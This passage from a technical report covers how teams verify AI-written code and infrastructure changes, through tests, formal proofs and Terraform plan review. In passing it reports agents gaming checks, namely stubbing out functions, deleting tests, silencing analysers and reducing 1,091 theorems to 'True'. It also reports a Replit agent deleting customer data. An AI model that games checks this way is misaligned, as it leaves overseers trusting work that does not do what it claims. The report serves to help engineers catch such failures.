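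| Alteration | Fee for a missing weight (expected 5) | Fee for 3 kg (expected 15) | Do the tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace `or 1` with `or 2` | 10 | 15 | Yes |
| Replace `5 *` with `6 *` | 6 | 18 | Yes |
| Delete the new line | Crash | 15 | Yes |
| Use 1 kg only if the weight is missing | 5 | 15 | No |

If a tool made only the first three alterations, the agent's tests would get a perfect score even though the function overcharges for e-books. Mutation testing checks whether the tests would detect changes to the current code. If that code is wrong, the tests may fail when someone corrects it.

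The fourth alteration is the correct fix. It differs from the agent's version only at 0 kg, and both versions pass the tests. An engineer who writes an alternative like this and sees it pass knows that the tests don't show which version is correct, and can then look for an input on which the two differ.

Mutation testing is better at finding tests that check too little. If the agent's test for a missing weight had checked only that the program didn't crash, it would still have passed after `or 1` was replaced with `or 2`. But the method is slow. With 200 alterations and tests that take ten minutes, a full run takes more than 33 hours, so a team may want to alter only the lines that a change touches. Some alterations, such as replacing `5 * weight` with `weight * 5`, don't affect behaviour, so no test can catch them and somebody has to identify them by hand.

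### Patches that pass and are still unacceptable

Research on coding agents can help estimate how often a passing test misleads, because many benchmarks grade agents by running tests. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent writes patches for 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, and an automated grader runs tests on each patch. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked whether the projects would accept the patches that pass.

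METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI patches that passed automated tests, even after adjusting for how often they refused human patches. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, including 265 that had passed the automated grader. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had long since merged, without being told which patches came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much maintainers' judgements vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

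A refused patch may still solve the problem. Maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal, such as poor code quality, damage to other code or failure to solve the problem. The Decoder emphasised that many refusals were for functional errors, but METR's own results suggest that the mix of reasons depends on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more problems than its predecessor but also produced more patches that passed the tests without doing what the issue required. For many problems where earlier patches had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's patches passed, and the only objection was poor code quality.

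Unlike in ordinary review, the agents in the study had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, and the maintainers couldn't run the tests themselves. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. It found some evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the trend was no longer significant when the analysis included only models that were the best at their release.

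The result is still a warning for teams that treat passing tests as approval. The benchmark's tests come from the projects' own work on the same problems, so they should be better than tests an agent writes for its own patch, yet patches that didn't work passed them.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

Tests can also fail a correct change. Suppose an earlier engineer handled missing weights with a helper function called `default_weight` and wrote a test that calls it by name. If an agent's change solves the same problem without the helper, it fails the test even though every customer pays the right fee.

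OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, found this kind of fault and explains that a pull request's tests can be too strict because their author wrote them to check one particular change, not to define what any correct solution must do. For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 problems have no such tests.

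METR found far fewer wrong rejections than OpenAI did. Its maintainers looked at 31 AI patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one of those problems. The two results are compatible because OpenAI looked for tests that could reject some correct solution, while METR checked whether particular patches were correct. Many patches that fail a bad test may also be bad. OpenAI also chose problems that models often failed, and those problems are the most likely to have overly strict tests.

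When a change fails a test, the submitter should find out whether the test checks something that a user or another program relies on. If they just tell the agent to make the test pass, the agent may turn a correct fix into a worse one. If the test is too strict, someone other than the author of the change should approve any correction to it, because blaming the test is also an easy way to excuse a faulty change.

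### Why the author should not write all the tests

In the shipping example, the agent's code wrongly treats a weight of 0 and a missing weight as the same case, and so do its tests. If the agent had written a test for 0, it might have recorded 5 euros as the correct fee. An engineer who later restored free shipping for e-books would then have seen a failing test and might have undone the repair. People make this kind of error too, since an engineer who forgets about digital goods when writing the code will probably forget about them when writing the tests.

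Authors also have an incentive to make the tests easier. An agent that has to make every test pass can weaken or delete one, as in the warehouse change, and a person with a deadline can do the same.

The simplest remedy is for someone who knows the shipping rules to write down a few cases, with the fee for each, before the agent starts. For this change, the list might include a missing weight and weights of 0, 0.5, 3, 30 and 31 kg. It takes a few minutes to write and would have caught the fault. Someone would also have to decide what fee to charge when the weight is missing. The team can let the agent add tests but require separate approval before anyone changes or removes an existing one. A second agent that sees only the request can suggest more cases, though it may overlook the same ones as the first.

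Tests that predate the change or come from other organisations are also independent of the change's author. None of the studies described here compared independent tests with the author's own, so the size of the benefit is unknown. METR's results show that independent tests can still have poor inputs.

### The Bun port

Tests matter most when a change is too large for anyone to read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used coding agents in May 2026 to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. People download Bun's command-line tool more than 22 million times a month. Sumner, who created Bun, wanted to prevent a class of memory faults that Zig allows and Rust's compiler mostly rejects. He has an interest in the port's success because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025,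 and he used an unreleased Anthropic model.

The old version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the change added more than a million. One person reading at 14 seconds per line, the pace of the overloaded reviewers in the earlier example, would need about 3,900 hours to read the additions, or almost two years of full-time work. The port took 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter article *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says the code took about two days to write. None of it worked at first, and the agents spent much of the remaining time getting it to compile and pass the tests.

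Sumner read a lot of the code beside the original, but he relied heavily on AI reviewers and on Bun's existing tests. The tests predated the port, so the agents that translated the code hadn't written them to suit it. They are also TypeScript programs that run on Bun and test it from the outside, so the same tests worked on both versions. On Linux, there were 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks.

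When Sumner asked the agents for code that compiled, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, and he had to change their instructions. Before merging, he checked by hand that the tests were actually running, and he reports that none were skipped or deleted. The change was merged on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports.

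This was strong evidence that the new version behaved like the old one in the cases the tests covered. By 8 July, when Sumner published his account, the team knew of 19 regressions that the tests had missed, and had fixed all of them. Three are especially instructive:

- **An odd number of bytes.** When certain text had an odd number of bytes, the old version ignored the last one and the new version crashed. Nobody had tested that boundary.
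- **A very large project.** An agent left a placeholder where the original had calculated a size. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more.
- **A difference between builds.** One piece of necessary work sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of the version users receive. The feature worked in the developers' build and broke in the released one.

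Comparing the old and new versions on suitable inputs would have exposed the first two. Exposing the third required testing the exact build that users would run.

The team has also expanded its fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program many generated inputs and checks for crashes. By July, the fuzzer had run the parts of Bun that read code and data files 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests. Crashes are easy to detect automatically, but a fuzzer that looked only for crashes would miss errors that don't cause one, such as a 5-euro fee for an e-book.

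Other checks supported the port. In one of Sumner's comparisons, a program that repeated the same task 2,000 times used 6,745 MB of memory on the old version and 609 MB on the new one. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, describes a similar comparison with a script that reproduced a memory leak on the old version. One of its engineers told Sumner that the new version handled the same failures "perfectly". Anthropic began shipping the port inside Claude Code in June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed program, confirming that it included the port.

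The first stable release came on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner, ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team had added 1,517 tests from the suite of Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. Other people wrote those tests for a different program, so the tests can catch assumptions that Bun's developers and agents share.

Users still found faults. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) listed fixes for 202 issues and marked 15 entries as regressions in version 1.4.0. One regression made web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less time out too early. The notes don't separate faults caused by the port from those caused by the version's many other changes, so the 15 can't be added to the 19. On 10 October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced fixes for another 166 issues. The totals of 202 and 166 include old faults as well as new ones, and a project with many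 active users will always have a long list.

Before the stable release, Piirainen criticised the port from a user's point of view in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. He pointed to repeated delays, more than 5,000 open pull requests and a month in which an automated account made 15,800 commits, compared with 790 by Sumner. He would have preferred a disciplined version in Zig that people understood. His concerns about whether people can keep up with the project are reasonable, but they do not measure how well the new version works.

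Sumner argues that anyone who understood the Zig version also understands the Rust one, because the agents translated the code almost line by line. In Naur's terms, the team kept its theory of the program because the structure stayed the same. That is plausible for developers who knew the old code, but it applies less to people who join later, and it will become less true as the team and its agents rewrite the translated parts. Passing all 60,624 tests doesn't show that anyone can explain the program.

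## Proving that a change keeps a stated property

Tests cover only the inputs someone tries, but a proof can cover all the inputs that a specification allows. An engineer first writes the specification, usually as a precondition that defines which inputs are valid and a postcondition that defines which outputs are correct for each of them. The proof then shows that the program gives a correct output for every valid input.

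A program can check such a proof step by step. In Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so if the kernel accepts an agent's thousand-line proof, the result holds even when no person can follow the proof or the code it is about. People still have to understand the statement that the agent proved and the assumptions the proof relied on.

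### Types and static analysis

The easiest way to establish a property is static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it. The most familiar such tool is a type checker, which works out what sort of value each part of a program can receive. If the shop's code had declared that a product's weight may be missing, a type checker would have reported the error behind the original crash before release, because the function multiplied the weight by 5 without handling that case. Other analysers look for known patterns of error, such as passing unchecked text from a web form to a database command.

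The agent's line, `weight or 1`, would pass the type checker, because 0 and 3 are both numbers. The team could use the type checker to protect e-books by giving digital goods their own type with no weight. Code that tried to read their weight would then fail the check.

Some languages rule out whole classes of faults. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that safe Rust prevents many memory faults. But these guarantees cover only general properties that the language's designers chose in advance, not rules specific to one program, such as the price of shipping an e-book. Analysers can raise false alarms, so most let programmers silence a check. Reviewers should look for silenced checks in the diff, because an agent that has to make code compile may silence a check instead of fixing the fault.

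### Comparing versions with a constraint solver

Equivalence checking compares the old and new versions on every input at once, not just on chosen ones as differential testing does. For the shipping fee, the property is that every weight that is present must give the old fee. A tool translates both versions into formulas and passes them to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. The engineer asks it for a violation:

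```
weight >= 0
old_fee = 5 * weight
new_fee = 5 * (1 if weight = 0, otherwise weight)
old_fee ≠ new_fee
```

The solver can reason by cases instead of trying weights one at a time. If the weight isn't 0, both fees are 5 times the weight, so the last condition fails. If the weight is 0, the fees are 0 and 5, and all four conditions hold. The solver returns a weight of 0 as a counterexample.

Suppose the engineer then corrects the line so that it substitutes 1 kg only when the weight is missing. The new fee is 5 times the weight whenever a weight is present. The solver reports that no solution exists, which proves the property for all weights that are present.

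Solvers answer simple queries like this quickly. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), a solver settled every equivalence query in under a second, though it compared logical formulas, not whole programs. Loops, memory and calls to other functions make the problem much harder, and no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

Tools therefore narrow the comparison. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of equivalence. Full equivalence requires both versions to give the same output for every input, including those that triggered old bugs, so no bug fix can satisfy it. Conditional equivalence requires the same output only where the old version behaved correctly. This suits the shipping fee change, because the old version crashed on missing weights and the new one has to behave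 differently there.

Their tool also ignores differences that don't affect the calling code. In one example, a function meant to shrink a box reduces its width but not its height, and a change fixes this. The calling code reads only the width. A language model proposes a contract, a short statement that the width falls by two, and a verifier rejects the contract if the old function doesn't satisfy it. The tool then uses the contract in place of the old function and proves that the change doesn't affect the calling code's behavior.

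On a public set of program pairs, the tool made no false equivalence proofs for the pairs it could decide, and it found nine pairs that the set had wrongly labelled as equivalent. It can still report a difference that doesn't exist. Its guarantee also doesn't cover cases where the new version runs forever on an input the old one could handle.

### AI systems that write verified code

Full verification checks a program against a statement of what it should do, so it doesn't require an older version for comparison. In the language Dafny, engineers write preconditions and postconditions beside the code, and a solver tries to prove that the code satisfies them. Verus does the same for Rust. If the solver can't complete the proof, the engineer adds intermediate facts, such as what remains true on each pass through a loop. In Lean, a person or an agent writes the proof, often with automated help.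 Writing the proof can take more work, but its author has other options when a solver runs out of time.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, wrote that engineers rarely used such methods, even for medical devices and aircraft, and attributed this to the work of writing proofs. He expected AI to make the methods mainstream. A few months earlier, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) had reported that language models, given the specifications, could write code and proofs for 82.2% of its tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean.

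Agents have since become much better at small tasks in Lean. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming problems. The best agent solved 59 from start to finish by the benchmark's own criterion, compared with one in the original evaluation. Where the benchmark's materials were sound, the success rate reached 96.2%.

Larger programs are harder to verify because a proof about one function often depends on facts about many others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean projects, each with a fixed set of specifications and a 90-minute limit. In results reported in August 2026, the best agent, running on GPT-5.5, wrote and fully verified 27 of the projects. It proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but a single unproved one can leave room for a serious fault.

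The grader rejected 14% of that agent's unfinished specifications for cheating. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof or add an axiom, which is an assumption that needs no proof. A team therefore needs to check for gaps and new axioms as well as confirm that Lean accepted the file.

The largest recent project translated the existing proof for CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the original program allows. CompCert's first verified version took about three person-years. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed parallel agents that moved version 3.17 from the proof assistant Rocq to another, Lean, in about six weeks. The result has 391,963 lines, and the agents used at least 83.5 billion tokens, the units in which language models process text. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents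 gave technical direction. The agents could consult the original proofs, so the six weeks are not an estimate of how long a new verified compiler would take.

### Verified code in industry

An authorization engine at Amazon Web Services (AWS) decides more than a billion times a second whether to allow a request. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe how AWS replaced this engine with a verified one that had to give the same answers. They wrote the new engine in Dafny and translated it into readable Java so that engineers who didn't know Dafny could review it.

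The work took four years, and the engine went live in 2024. It has 2,751 lines of implementation in Dafny, 11,570 lines of specification and proof, and 1,557 lines that describe Java's standard libraries. The team spent about a third of its effort writing the specification, proofs and implementation, a third translating the code into Java, and a third testing. The new engine is three times as fast as the old one, and AWS has since been able to change it quickly because the team can prove that each optimisation meets the same specification.

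The team still needed its tests. In 2023, it ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests and compared their answers. Some differed because the specification left out subtleties of the old engine's behaviour. The team went through eight versions before the two engines agreed on 10^15 requests.

Verification can take less work if a team proves properties of a simplified model of the code. For Cedar, a language in which developers write permission rules, AWS reports 1,673 lines of Lean model and 5,714 lines of proof, compared with 24,915 lines of production code in Rust. The hardest proof took 18 person-days. AWS hasn't proved the production code correct, but it uses differential testing to check that code against the model. Shah (2024) reports in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* that this testing found 25 bugs, while failed proof attempts found four.

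Microsoft instead verifies the Rust code its engineers write for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library used in Windows. Agents write most of the proofs, and people concentrate on reviewing the specifications. Test builds of Windows already include two verified algorithms. Microsoft says agents greatly speed up work that used to take specialists months, but gives no figures.

### Understanding the specification instead of the code

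The main objection to proof is that a reviewer who couldn't explain the code must now decide whether the specification is right, and may be no better at that. Chakarov and colleagues reply that a specification is easier to read than optimised code. The core of theirs takes three lines: refuse a request if any rule denies it, otherwise allow it if some rule allows it, and otherwise refuse it. They could also test the specification against the old engine, but most changes have no such reference for the behaviour they are meant to introduce.

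In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much depends on the specification. They wrote formal specifications for the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and had Claude Opus 4.8 solve the problems with different kinds of help.

| Help given to the agent | Problems whose hidden tests passed |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
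| The files and functions to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

The ranges cover three verification systems. A correct specification helped a lot, but Ma and colleagues produced theirs with access to the correct patch and the hidden tests, which a team doesn't have before it fixes a fault.

Agents usually proved that their code met specifications they had written themselves. But in a separate test of specification writing, only 56% of the specifications passed an audit by other AI systems. Most of those that failed described some of the required behaviour correctly but left out the rest. A valid proof that an agent's code meets its own specification may therefore not cover the part of the change that matters.

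The same study suggests why teams might want proof despite this difficulty. Of the patches written without help, 85.0% passed the tests, but only 58.2% also matched the project's own fix on every input tried in a search for differences. Ma and colleagues describe the gap as about a quarter of the passing patches, but 26.8 points out of 85 is closer to a third. Some of the patches that differed may still be acceptable, since a bug report can allow more than one behaviour.

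People also write poor specifications. *Intent Formalization* (2026) discusses a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification requires every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbids duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it as strong, yet a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require the result to include every shared element.

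CLEVER's authors wrote its reference specifications by hand, but Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 problems. The authors reviewed and accepted every finding. Another 13 descriptions had more than one defensible reading, so two careful people could write different specifications from the same request.

Wang and colleagues found the most extreme version of this fault in their compiler. Their first audit showed that agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which anyone can prove about any program. The files had still compiled without errors. The team could restore the statements in time because it audited them before starting the main work on proofs. Review and repair used about 59% of the project's recorded tokens.

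The number of theorems proved is a poor measure of safety. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that an almost fully automated system proved over 1,200 theorems about three existing programs. The real bugs the system found in a drone autopilot are better evidence of its value.

### Testing a specification

Engineers can test a specification much as they test code. Suppose the engineer at the shop writes "for every weight greater than 0, the new fee equals the old fee". This plausible specification excludes e-books, so the agent's faulty line satisfies it. The table shows several checks the engineer could make.

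| Check | Use on the shipping fee | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Verify a version known to be wrong | The agent's line should fail | The precondition leaves out a weight of 0 |
| Write a useless program that passes | Charge 1,000 euros whenever the weight is missing | No rule covers missing weights |
| Run the specification on known cases | Compare its fees with those on past orders | The rate per kilogram is wrong |
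| Prove an expected consequence | Show that every order of digital goods ships free | The rules contradict the shop's policy |
| Look for one valid input | Find a weight that satisfies the precondition | No input is valid, so every program passes |

Ma and colleagues used several of these checks. Each specification had to reject the code from before the fix and most slightly altered versions of the correct code. AI systems also wrote correct and faulty programs and checked that the verifier accepted only the correct ones. Microsoft runs its specifications on the official test data for each cryptographic standard. Chakarov and colleagues proved 52 consequences they expected to hold, including that a rule denying access always overrides one allowing it.

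A prover can also show that a specification is impossible to satisfy. While preparing their benchmark, Ye and colleagues let agents submit such proofs, which exposed errors that human reviewers had missed.

None of these checks can establish that a specification is complete. According to Sosso and colleagues, earlier automated testing had flagged only 18 of CLEVER's 161 problems as defective. Someone who knows the change's purpose still has to read the specification, preferably not the person or agent that wrote the code. For the shipping fee, that reader has to notice that the proved property doesn't cover missing weights.

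### What proofs usually leave out

Most of these proofs cover a program's outputs but not its running time or memory use. A proof about the shipping fee, for example, would hold even if the function took a minute to run. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that was easier to verify. Wang and colleagues could not finish practical tests of the first working version of their compiler because it was too slow on some programs.

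A proof about one request may also not cover what happens when thousands arrive at once, or when two requests change the same record. Engineers can verify concurrent programs, but they need specifications that describe the possible orders of events. Vero excludes most concurrent programs because they were hard to translate into Lean.

When engineers prove something about a program, they can only assume how services outside it behave. For the earlier warehouse change, an engineer could prove that every attempt carries the same order number, but would have to assume that the warehouse ignores repeats. If it doesn't, customers still receive four parcels, even though the proof is valid.

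Assumptions about the program's surroundings can also be wrong. A solver may treat weights as exact numbers, although Python rounds most decimal fractions. Ma and colleagues verified models of their Python patches written in other languages, so their guarantee depends on tests and AI audits that check whether the models match the patches. Even CompCert's proof covers only the steps after the compiler has read the program's text and before other tools turn the result into an executable file.

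### When a proof is worth its cost

Static analysis takes so little effort that a team can run it on every change. An equivalence check is worthwhile when a change should preserve most behaviour and the affected code is small and makes few calls to outside services. Bug fixes in a pricing function, optimisations and code cleanups often qualify.

Full verification needs stronger reasons. A fault should be expensive or impossible to undo, and someone should be able to state the required property without reading the new code, for example from a public standard, a legal rule or the behaviour of an older version. The property should also change less often than the code, so that the team can reuse the specification. It helps if engineers can separate the critical code from the rest. Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*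 describes how AWS did this for the software that isolates its customers' virtual machines. Even so, the verification produced 330,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics.

Cedar's hardest proof took 18 person-days, or 144 hours at eight hours a day. A close-tier review at the shop takes an hour and a half of reviewers' time, so the shop could do 96 of these reviews in the same 144 hours. A proof that takes this much work would make sense for a component that changes constantly or could cause losses far greater than 18 days' pay. Agents may now write the proof at much lower cost, but people still have to agree on the specification and keep it up to date.

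By these criteria, the shop should run the solver on the shipping fee, since the property fits on one line and the check takes little time. It should not try to prove that the new payment retries are safe, because their safety depends mainly on the payment company's software.

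## Checking configuration and infrastructure changes

The effect of most configuration changes depends on software outside the diff. For example, `payment_retries = 3` is only a value that another program reads, whereas a line of code usually specifies much of its own behaviour.

The effect of a setting also depends on the state of the live system. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that repair running systems, includes a hotel-booking program with a time limit of 50 milliseconds per request and up to 30 retries. Under 3,000 requests a second, a brief shortage of processor time made every request time out, and the program sent them all again. The retries kept the system overloaded after the shortage had ended, although the same settings would have done no harm under light traffic.

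If a setting is missing, the program uses its default, which may change in a new version. Configuration also tends to have few tests. Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-InfraBench* that most open-source infrastructure projects lacked comprehensive tests, so they had to write tests for their own benchmark. Many configuration tests only repeat the values in the file. For example, a test that checks that the timeout equals five seconds will pass even if five seconds is a bad limit.

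Many programs reread their settings without a new release, so a bad value can reach every server within minutes. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one large cloud service that attributed 12.5% of severe incidents to configuration errors and 27.0% to code errors.

### A renamed database

With infrastructure as code, engineers describe servers, networks and permissions in files, and a tool creates or changes the real ones to match. Terraform, one of the most widely used such tools, keeps a state file that maps each resource name in the code to the real resource.

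Suppose that the shop's order database has the name `main` in these files, and an engineer asks a coding agent to make the names clearer. The agent changes one line:

```
- resource "aws_db_instance" "main" {
+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
    engine         = "postgres"
    instance_class = "db.m5.large"
  }
```

In ordinary code, a consistent change of name doesn't alter what the program does, and a reviewer could approve it in seconds. In Terraform, the name is the only link between the file and the real database. The state file lists a database under `main`, which no longer appears in the code, so Terraform plans to destroy it. The code now describes `orders`, for which the state file has no entry, so Terraform plans to create it. The dry run shows both steps, here in shortened form:

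```
- aws_db_instance.main     will be destroyed
+ aws_db_instance.orders   will be created

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The new database would have the right size and settings but no orders in it. To avoid this, the agent should have declared the move:

```
+ moved {
+   from = aws_db_instance.main
+   to   = aws_db_instance.orders
+ }
```

Terraform then changes the name in its state file and leaves the database unchanged. The dry run shows the move and ends with "0 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy".

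A common safeguard, `prevent_destroy`, fails when a resource is renamed. Engineers write it inside the resource's description, so it moves to the new name with the rest of the description and no longer protects the old one. Deletion protection in AWS still works because it is a setting on the database itself.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers 349,156 infrastructure pull requests on GitHub, most of them classified by a language model. It estimates that 15.2% of agents' refactorings, which are supposed to leave the deployed system unchanged, could destroy or replace a resource that holds data. The figure is tentative because the sample used to check the model contained only three destructive changes. Across all types of change, 8.5% of people's pull requests were destructive, compared with 4.5% or less of agents'. Reviewers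 should therefore not assume that a change labelled "refactoring" is safe, whoever wrote it.

### Reading a dry run

Before opening the dry run, the reviewer should write down how many resources the change should add, alter and destroy. For a rename, all three numbers are zero, so the reviewer could have spotted the agent's mistake from the summary line alone.

The reviewer should then find every resource that Terraform will destroy or replace, and check whether it holds data. A replacement is easy to overlook because editing a single setting can cause it. Terraform marks the setting responsible with "forces replacement". Some values appear as "known after apply", which means nobody can check them yet. The dry run may also contain changes that nobody requested, often because someone altered the live system by hand. If an engineer raised the number of web servers from four to eight during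 a sale and never updated the files, the next dry run will propose going back to four.

Searching for these marks first is more important for larger changes. In the study by Barrak and colleagues, the median pull request changed 71 lines when a person wrote it and 302 when an agent wrote it but a person's account submitted it.

A dry run predicts which resources will change, but not how the programs on them will behave. It lists enlarging a database as an in-place update, even if the change restarts the database and stops the checkout for several minutes. The cloud provider can also reject a step that looked fine in the dry run, for example because the shop has reached its server quota. If a step fails, Terraform doesn't undo the steps it has already completed.

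The live system may also change between preview and execution. If a reviewer approves a dry run on Tuesday and Terraform computes a fresh plan when the team applies the change on Thursday, it may carry out steps that nobody has reviewed. The team can avoid this by saving the approved plan and applying that one. Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state file has since changed, but this check doesn't detect changes made directly in the cloud provider's control panel. For a close-tier change, the team should run the preview again just before applying the change and stop if the result differs.

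All of this relies on a state file that the whole team shares. Barrak and colleagues found that 7.7% of agents' pull requests and 7.6% of people's introduced a configuration without a shared state file. A teammate who runs Terraform without the shared file may get a plan to create everything again.

### Schema checks and policy rules

Schema validation checks a file against a list of permitted settings and their value types. It catches misspelled or invented settings and text in place of a number. Like static analysis of code, it is fast enough to run on every change. It accepts the new database name, and it would also accept 3,000 payment retries unless someone had set a maximum.

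Policy rules are short programs that refuse changes with certain properties. Many teams run them with a tool called Open Policy Agent. A rule for the shop could read:

```
refuse the change if
    the dry run deletes or replaces a resource, and
    the resource is a database, and
    nobody on the database team has approved the deletion
```

This rule has to check the dry run output. Checking only the files would let the new name through, since both versions describe a permitted database. Policy rules apply equally to every submitter and aren't affected by fatigue, but they catch only what somebody thought to forbid. They also lose their value if engineers routinely grant exemptions to get work through.

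### Network paths and access permissions

Some changes are dangerous only when combined with other settings. Suppose an agent allows a shop's reporting server to connect to the order database. An old firewall rule, in a file the agent didn't touch, lets anyone on the internet connect to the reporting server. Neither rule alone exposes the database, but together they allow an intruder who takes over the reporting server to reach it.

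Network reachability analysis finds such paths without sending any traffic. A tool builds a model of the network from its routes and firewall rules, then computes which machines can connect to which. The reviewer compares the results before and after the change, and every new path needs a reason. The analysis misses anything outside the model, such as a partner company's network. It also doesn't show whether the program at the end of a path requires a password.

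Analysis of access permissions works in a similar way. Suppose the program that prints invoices fails with an "access denied" error, and the agent fixes it by allowing the program every action on all of the shop's stored files. This change may appear in the diff as just two asterisks. The analysis lists the new actions the program could take, including deleting every invoice, and the reviewer can ask that the program be allowed only to read one folder instead. Indirect permissions are harder to find. A program that is allowed to edit its own permissions, or to start a server with wider ones, can do far more than its listed permissions suggest.

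Barrak and colleagues found that 24.1% of agents' pull requests that added to existing infrastructure also broadened permissions. Many of these broader permissions were probably justified, because new parts of a system need access to old ones. Across all types of change, pull requests that agents opened under people's accounts broadened permissions more often than people's own pull requests (14.2% against 9.8%), but the difference was within the study's margin of error.

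### A trial in a copy of the system

Applying the change to a copy shows effects that a preview can only predict, such as a step that the provider rejects or a restart that takes ten minutes. But a copy usually has less data and traffic and uses simulated partners, so the hotel program's retries might not have caused trouble there.

Testing on a copy of the system can miss a change that makes Terraform destroy the database and create a new one. If the team's scripts load sample orders into any empty database, they will fill the new one and every test will pass. The reviewer has to check that a record made in the copy before the change still exists afterwards.

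The copy must also be separate from the live system. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which an agent run by Replit, a programming platform, deleted data from a customer's application. Replit acknowledged that it had not separated development data from live data well enough. It restored the deleted data and made separate databases the default.

### What the checks find in AI-written infrastructure code

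In 2025, AI systems seldom wrote working infrastructure at the first attempt. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) reports that AWS accepted and built 30.2% of the systems described by Claude 3.5 and 26.8% of those described by Claude 3.7. With up to 25 attempts and the error messages from each, both models reached 98%. Security did not improve as much. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) report in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* that only 8.4% of the earlier study's results met its security rules after several rounds of feedback. Error messages help an agent get a system running, but an insecure system can run without producing any.

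Editing existing files was also difficult. Tarasova and colleagues gave models 100 changes to make in real projects, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 34%. All the models they tested are now well out of date.

Some early scores are unreliable for another reason. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) found that only 59% of the reference answers supplied with IaC-Eval, a common benchmark, passed Terraform's dry run. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) corrected and updated 186 of the benchmark's tasks, then put each AI-written answer through schema validation, a dry run and policy rules describing the task's requirements. The table shows where answers failed when the models had one attempt and no documentation.

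| First check failed | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | 76 | 28 |
| Dry run | 15 | 14 |
| Policy rules | 18 | 28 |
| None (success) | 77 | 116 |

The newer model made far fewer errors that a schema check can catch. Of its 70 failures, 28 were valid files that had a workable plan but did not do what the task required. As models improve, a team should expect schema checks to catch fewer errors and put more effort into the later checks.

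Many policy failures came from missing information. With documentation and three retries, GPT-4o succeeded on 84.4% of the tasks. When Jouini also showed it the text of the rules, its success rate rose to 93.0% and policy failures fell from 14 to three. Teams should therefore give agents the rules in advance, though an agent that sees a rule can follow its wording and miss its purpose.

Vargas and colleagues tested seven models on 17 storage, encryption and network tasks with two security scanners. Without security instructions, none of the three large commercial models produced a configuration that passed every rule in the stricter scanner, Checkov. With the rules spelled out, Claude Opus 4 passed 23.1% of the time, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed less than 2% of the time. One missing log setting was enough to fail, so a configuration that failed wasn't necessarily open to attack.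 The other scanner, Trivy, counted only problems of at least medium severity, and Claude Opus 4 passed it 92.5% of the time.

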